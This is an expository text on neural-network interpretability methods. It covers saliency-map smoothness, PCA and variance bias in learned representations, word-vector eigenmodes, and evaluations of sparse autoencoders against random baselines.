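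| Method | ReLU: expected frequency | ReLU: gap | Softplus ($\beta = 0.9$): expected frequency | Softplus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The softplus network's ordinary gradient is smoother than any of the processed maps from the ReLU network. This gradient's gap is zero by definition because it is unprocessed. Guided backpropagation also has a gap of zero on the softplus network, probably because its special rule applies only to ReLUs, so here it computes the ordinary gradient. In ResNet-50, a standard ReLU network, GradCAM had the lowest expected frequency and the largest gap of the methods tested.

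This measure of faithfulness compares only how grainy two maps are, so a gradient for the wrong class could have a gap near zero. It also treats the ordinary gradient as the correct explanation. That is reasonable if we want to know how small changes to the input affect the output, but on BlockMNIST the ordinary gradient highlighted a pattern even though erasing it didn't change the predictions.

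## Do the dominant directions of a representation show what a model uses?

The dominant directions show only part of what a model uses. A layer represents an input as a list of activations, and PCA finds the directions along which these lists vary most. But a network can depend just as much on a feature with a tenth of the variance, because later layers can make up for small activations with larger weights. Dominant directions are more informative for word vectors, because training word vectors amounts to finding those directions. Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders instead of PCA, but these can also produce features that are easy to describe yet reveal little about what the model has learnt.

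### Why analysts run PCA on activations

A layer of a language model may have thousands of neurons, too many to inspect one by one. Analysts therefore record the activations for many inputs, subtract the mean, compute the principal components and plot each input on the first two. In an early use of principal component analysis (PCA) on a neural network, Jeffrey Elman followed the hidden activations of a small recurrent network in 1991 as it read a sentence word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). PCA needs no labels, so it can reveal groupings that nobody thought to look for.

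The first $m$ principal components give the most accurate linear reconstruction of the activations possible with any $m$ directions, measured by squared error. Whether that reconstruction preserves the model's decisions depends on the later layers.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a score for this. They represent concepts as directions in a layer's activations and keep only the activations' dot products with those directions, setting small values to zero. A small extra network $g$ turns these numbers back into activations, and the rest of the original network, $h$, classifies the result. The completeness score is

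$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy using only the concepts} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the original network} - \text{chance}}.$$

The completeness score applies to the whole set of concepts. Suppose each concept is one of ten random bits, and a model reports whether an odd number of them are 1. Someone who knows only nine of the bits can only guess the answer, so a set of nine correct concepts has a completeness of 0 and the full set of ten has a completeness of 1.

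Yeh and colleagues prove that the first $m$ principal components maximise a squared-error version of this score under these conditions:

- $h$ preserves distances, so any two activations are exactly as far apart as the outputs they lead to.
- The network assigns probability 1 to the correct class of every example.
- Each input has a single activation vector, the concept scores are plain dot products, and $g$ is linear.

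The proof starts with PCA, which minimises the squared error in the activations. Because $h$ preserves distances, the same components minimise the squared error in the outputs. The outputs equal the labels, so these components also minimise the error in predicting the labels.

These conditions are stricter than they look, because if $h$ preserves distances and every output is exactly right, all activations of a class must coincide and any two classes must be equally far apart. This is the geometry of neural collapse. When the classes are equally common, the variance is then the same in every direction that separates them, so any $m$ perpendicular directions among them would work as well as the ones PCA returns.

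Yeh and colleagues call their assumptions "extremely stringent". In an ordinary network, nonlinear layers can turn a small error in the activations into a different answer. They also note that principal components may not mean anything to people. In their test on images of coloured shapes, the ten image parts closest to one component all contained two different shapes.

### An easy feature and a hard one

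To test whether variance reflects importance, we need a network in which we know how important each feature is. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained such networks in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. A four-layer network received 32 random bits and had to report an easy feature, the value of one bit, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The remaining bits were noise.

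The two features were independent, and each had its own output. The last layer was a linear classifier that computed both outputs from the same activations. The trained networks classified both features perfectly on new inputs. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses the same experiment, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in those activations and the hard one only about 5%.

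On a plot of the first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The network also computed the hard feature, but the plot didn't show it. When Lampinen and colleagues reduced the activations to two components, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to classify the hard feature better than chance. With more easy features in the task, the hard feature moved to even later components.

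They also checked that the low-variance direction affected the output. For each feature, they computed the difference $\delta$ between the average activations with and without the feature, then added or subtracted multiples of $\delta$. This could flip the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing any answer about the other feature, unless they pushed extremely far along the hard direction.

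The hard feature needed a smaller push. If a feature is present in a fraction $p$ of the inputs, its contribution to the variance is

$$p(1-p)\,\|\delta\|^2.$$

Both features were present half the time, so a tenfold difference in variance means $\delta$ was about 3.2 times as long for the easy feature. The network's output was therefore more sensitive to a unit step along the direction with less variance. PCA and the AGOP would rank these two directions in opposite orders.

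### Learning order and frequency

Part of the difference comes from the order of learning. The networks learnt the easy feature almost immediately, but its variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the networks learnt the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on the hard feature first, the difference shrank, though the easy feature still dominated.

Another part arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in many ways. To decide whether exactly one of two bits is 1, it can check that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". These intermediate results produce different patterns of activation, and the final answer accounts for only some of the variance in them.

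To include this variance, Lampinen and colleagues measured how much the activations depended on any pattern of the four relevant bits, not only on whether their sum was odd. The gap remained large when the networks learnt both features together but disappeared when they learnt the hard feature first. Learning order and the variety of possible computations together therefore explain most of the bias, but neither is enough alone.

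A feature's frequency also affects how much of the representation's variance it explains. In another experiment, the networks learnt two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of the inputs and the other in 10%. Within each kind, the rarer feature explained less variance, although the networks' outputs were perfect for all four. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features develop earlier because they receive more gradient updates.

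Some of this effect is arithmetic. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a feature present half the time and 0.09 for one present a tenth of the time, so the rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance even if both moved the activations equally far. An analyst who relies on variance would thus overlook rare features even in a network that represents them as strongly as common ones when they occur.

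The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. Lampinen and colleagues also found it in transformers, where features the model had to output earlier also took up more variance. Colour dominated shape in image networks without shortcut connections between layers, but shape dominated colour in ResNets, which have such connections, even though ResNets also learnt colour first. Networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, ended with a slight bias towards the hard feature.

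Dominant features can also become more important when a new classifier is trained on the network's activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained such classifiers on a trained network's activations, with labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. We would expect this from the principal-components bias, since gradient descent learns fastest along directions of large variance. A feature's variance may therefore be a poor guide to what the current network uses but a better guide to what a new classifier trained on its activations will use.

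### When similar representations hide different computations

Researchers often compare two networks, or a network and a brain, without matching individual neurons. In representational similarity analysis, they measure the distance between each system's responses to every pair of inputs. The similarity score is the correlation between the two systems' lists of distances.

Features with more variance affect these distances more. In the example with shares of 50% and 5%, changing the easy feature adds ten times as much to the squared distance as changing the hard one. A network that computes both features therefore looks much like one that computes only the easy feature, and very different from one that computes only the hard feature. In some comparisons by Lampinen and colleagues, two networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to each other than either did to a network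 trained on easy features alone. Using the angle between activations instead of the distance gave similar results.

In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues warn that this could affect neuroscience. Researchers sometimes treat the similarity between two people's brain recordings as the limit on how well a model could match them, and the remaining variation as noise. But if people compute the same hard feature in different ways, some of that variation is part of the computation. A model could match the recordings as well as another person's brain does and still lack the feature. It is unknown whether brains have the same bias as these networks.

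Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a way to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The system computes the right answer, but the patterns in its intermediate values don't reveal what those values stand for.

### Word vectors and topics

Dominant directions are more informative in word2vec and similar models, which assign a vector to each word. They learn only from how often words occur near each other. If $P(i)$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P(i,j)$ the frequency with which $i$ and $j$ occur together, the relevant quantity is the ratio

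$$R_{ij} = \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}.$$

The ratio is 1 for unrelated words and larger for words that appear together more often than chance predicts. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) builds on a 2025 result by Dhruva Karkada and colleagues. They showed that such models learn the leading eigenvectors, or modes, of a normalised co-occurrence matrix $M$, which is close to the logarithm of $R$. The models learn these modes one after another. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the leading modes corresponded to recognisable topics.

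A simplified model explains this order. Suppose the rows of a matrix $W$ are word vectors that start out tiny, and we train them with the squared loss to make $WW^\top$ match $M$. Each mode then grows according to the equation that Saxe and colleagues found for two-layer linear networks, with its eigenvalue as its strength. Stronger modes therefore develop earlier, and modes with negative eigenvalues never develop.

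The number of dimensions in the vectors limits how many modes they can hold. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) describes how extra dimensions add progressively finer modes. Vectors with few dimensions might separate animals from plants, and adding more could also separate birds from fish.

Other theories explain why the modes can have meanings. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) treats each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as plural or singular, that affect which words it occurs with. In this model, some eigenvectors of $R$ stand for single attributes and others for products of several attributes. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) assumes instead that every text mixes $K$ topics, each with its own word frequencies. Subtracting 1 from every entry of $R$ then leaves exactly $K-1$ modes,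 which together encode how strongly each word belongs to each topic. A single mode may still mix several topics, because eigenvectors must be at right angles even when the topics are not.

Word vectors are a special case because they are trained only to reproduce co-occurrences, so the largest modes matter most by definition, as in a linear autoencoder. A classifier is trained to predict labels, so a mode that dominates its inputs may have no effect on its output.

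### Topics or word frequency

Even for word vectors, the leading direction depends on how we normalise the data. Suppose a language has only four words. "Team" and "song" each make up 40% of the text, and "goalkeeper" and "oboe" 10% each. Two words from the same topic occur together 1.5 times as often as they would by chance, and two words from different topics 0.5 times as often.

| Matrix | Leading eigenvector (team, goalkeeper, song, oboe) | What it shows |
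|---|---|---|
| $P(i,j)$ | Multiple of (4, 1, 4, 1) | Word frequency |
| $R$ | Multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1) | What all words share |
| $R$ minus 1 | Multiple of (1, 1, −1, −1) | Topic |

The topic direction appears in all three matrices, but it has the largest eigenvalue only after we remove the effects of frequency and the shared offset. In the unnormalised matrix, its eigenvalue is half that of the frequency direction.

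In 2017, Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath reported that the top two principal components of common word vectors encoded word frequency. Removing the mean and a few leading directions made the vectors better at standard language tasks. Lampinen and colleagues also cite a 2022 finding that word frequency biases the cosine similarity between word embeddings. These results are about word vectors, and the leading directions inside a large language model may have other causes. For example, in the output weights that *Learning to Read Out* examined, the leading direction was an offset shared by the whole vocabulary.

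A frequency direction may be useful to the model, because a language model's best prediction of the next word without any context is based on how frequent each word is. The direction could therefore affect every output without explaining why the model chose "oboe" in a particular sentence. Removing it and measuring how the predictions change would show whether the model depends on it, which its variance can't show.

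### Directions found with and without labels

Analysts with labelled examples can look for a concept directly, using the difference of class means, a linear probe or the AGOP of a nonlinear predictor. PCA relies on variance alone, which made it less accurate than the difference of means or the best linear weights in the heartbeat dataset.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of method on two Gemma-2 language models in AxBench, a benchmark from 2025. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, ahead of PCA. Asking for a concept in the prompt was the best way to steer the models' text towards it, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

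However, labels can only help find concepts someone has already thought of. PCA and sparse autoencoders remain attractive because they might reveal others.

### Sparse autoencoders

PCA can find at most as many directions as there are neurons, and the directions must be at right angles. Many researchers suspect that networks represent far more features than that, with only a few active at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover them. It maps an activation vector $x$ to a much longer list $z$, whose entries are mostly zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from it:

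$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b'.$$

Here, $f$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry is a latent, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat x\|^2$ while keeping the number of active latents small.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders still favour features with large variance because they are trained to minimise squared error. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations with known features. They created 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each example, using some much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to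 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions even when no feature is rare. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%.

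### Trained and random language models

In a real language model, nobody knows the true features, so researchers often judge latents by how easy they are to describe. A language model reads the passages that activate a latent most and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict which other passages, or which words in them, activate the latent. Accurate predictions give the latent a high automatic interpretability score.

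Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea behind Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test to these scores. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on the activations of several versions of each:

- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
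- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place;
- a control that replaced the embedding of every token (a word or part of a word) with fresh noise each time it occurred.

The scores covered 100 latents per autoencoder. In many settings, the scores for the random models were close to those for the trained model, while the control's scores were near chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well.

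The examples suggest why. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, medical training devices or running shoes. Each token starts with the same embedding wherever it occurs, and random layers preserve enough of that similarity for a latent to detect the token. Such a latent is easy to describe, but it responds to the word regardless of its meaning.

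Heap and colleagues found that the entropy of a latent's activation across tokens does distinguish trained models from random ones. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is $-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$. It is 0 for a latent that responds to a single token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers. In the random models, it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers.

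The control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone is not enough. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported that interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a difference in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that chess differs from language. Individual words are rare and have meanings, so simply detecting them looks like an insight, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare or visible in a single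 symbol.

One could also argue that the latents are accurate, because a random network does pass on information about its input words and the latents correctly describe that information. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility. Their result shows that a high average score isn't evidence of learnt computation, but autoencoders may still find more in trained models than in random ones.

### Autoencoders with random parts

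Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and instead randomised parts of the autoencoder. If standard tests measure whether an autoencoder has found the right directions, one that can't learn its directions should score badly. They trained several versions on Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations, each with 73,728 latents. The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK autoencoders with about 160 active latents.

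| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept detection with one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions stay within a cosine of 0.8 of random starting directions | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random decoder directions | 43.0% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Fixed random decoder directions with the covariance of the activations | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
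| Fixed random encoder weights | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The detection test picks the latent that best distinguishes examples of a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and measures how accurately that latent classifies new examples. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test changes latents to make the model say, for example, that Paris is in Japan, without changing which language it says people there speak.

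Random directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations tend to point towards the principal components. They explained more variance than evenly spread random directions but scored nearly the same on detection and editing. Matching the dominant directions therefore improved reconstruction without making the latents noticeably more useful.

In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the fully trained versions explained significantly more variance than the restricted ones in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for detection and 20 of 30 for editing, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the restricted versions "match" them is too strong. But the differences in detection are often small, and with tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

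The version whose directions can move slightly has the strongest results, including an interpretability score of 0.88 compared with 0.90 for full training. But its directions can still learn a great deal about the features. Each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the variance explained to 69.1% and the editing score to 0.68, and even that limit allows a cosine of 0.31.

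The versions with fixed directions are a stricter test, and the gap in explained variance is large for them. But the experiments on artificial data showed that explaining variance doesn't guarantee finding the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues use their results to criticize how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not the method itself, and suggest that any new design should clearly outperform these baselines.
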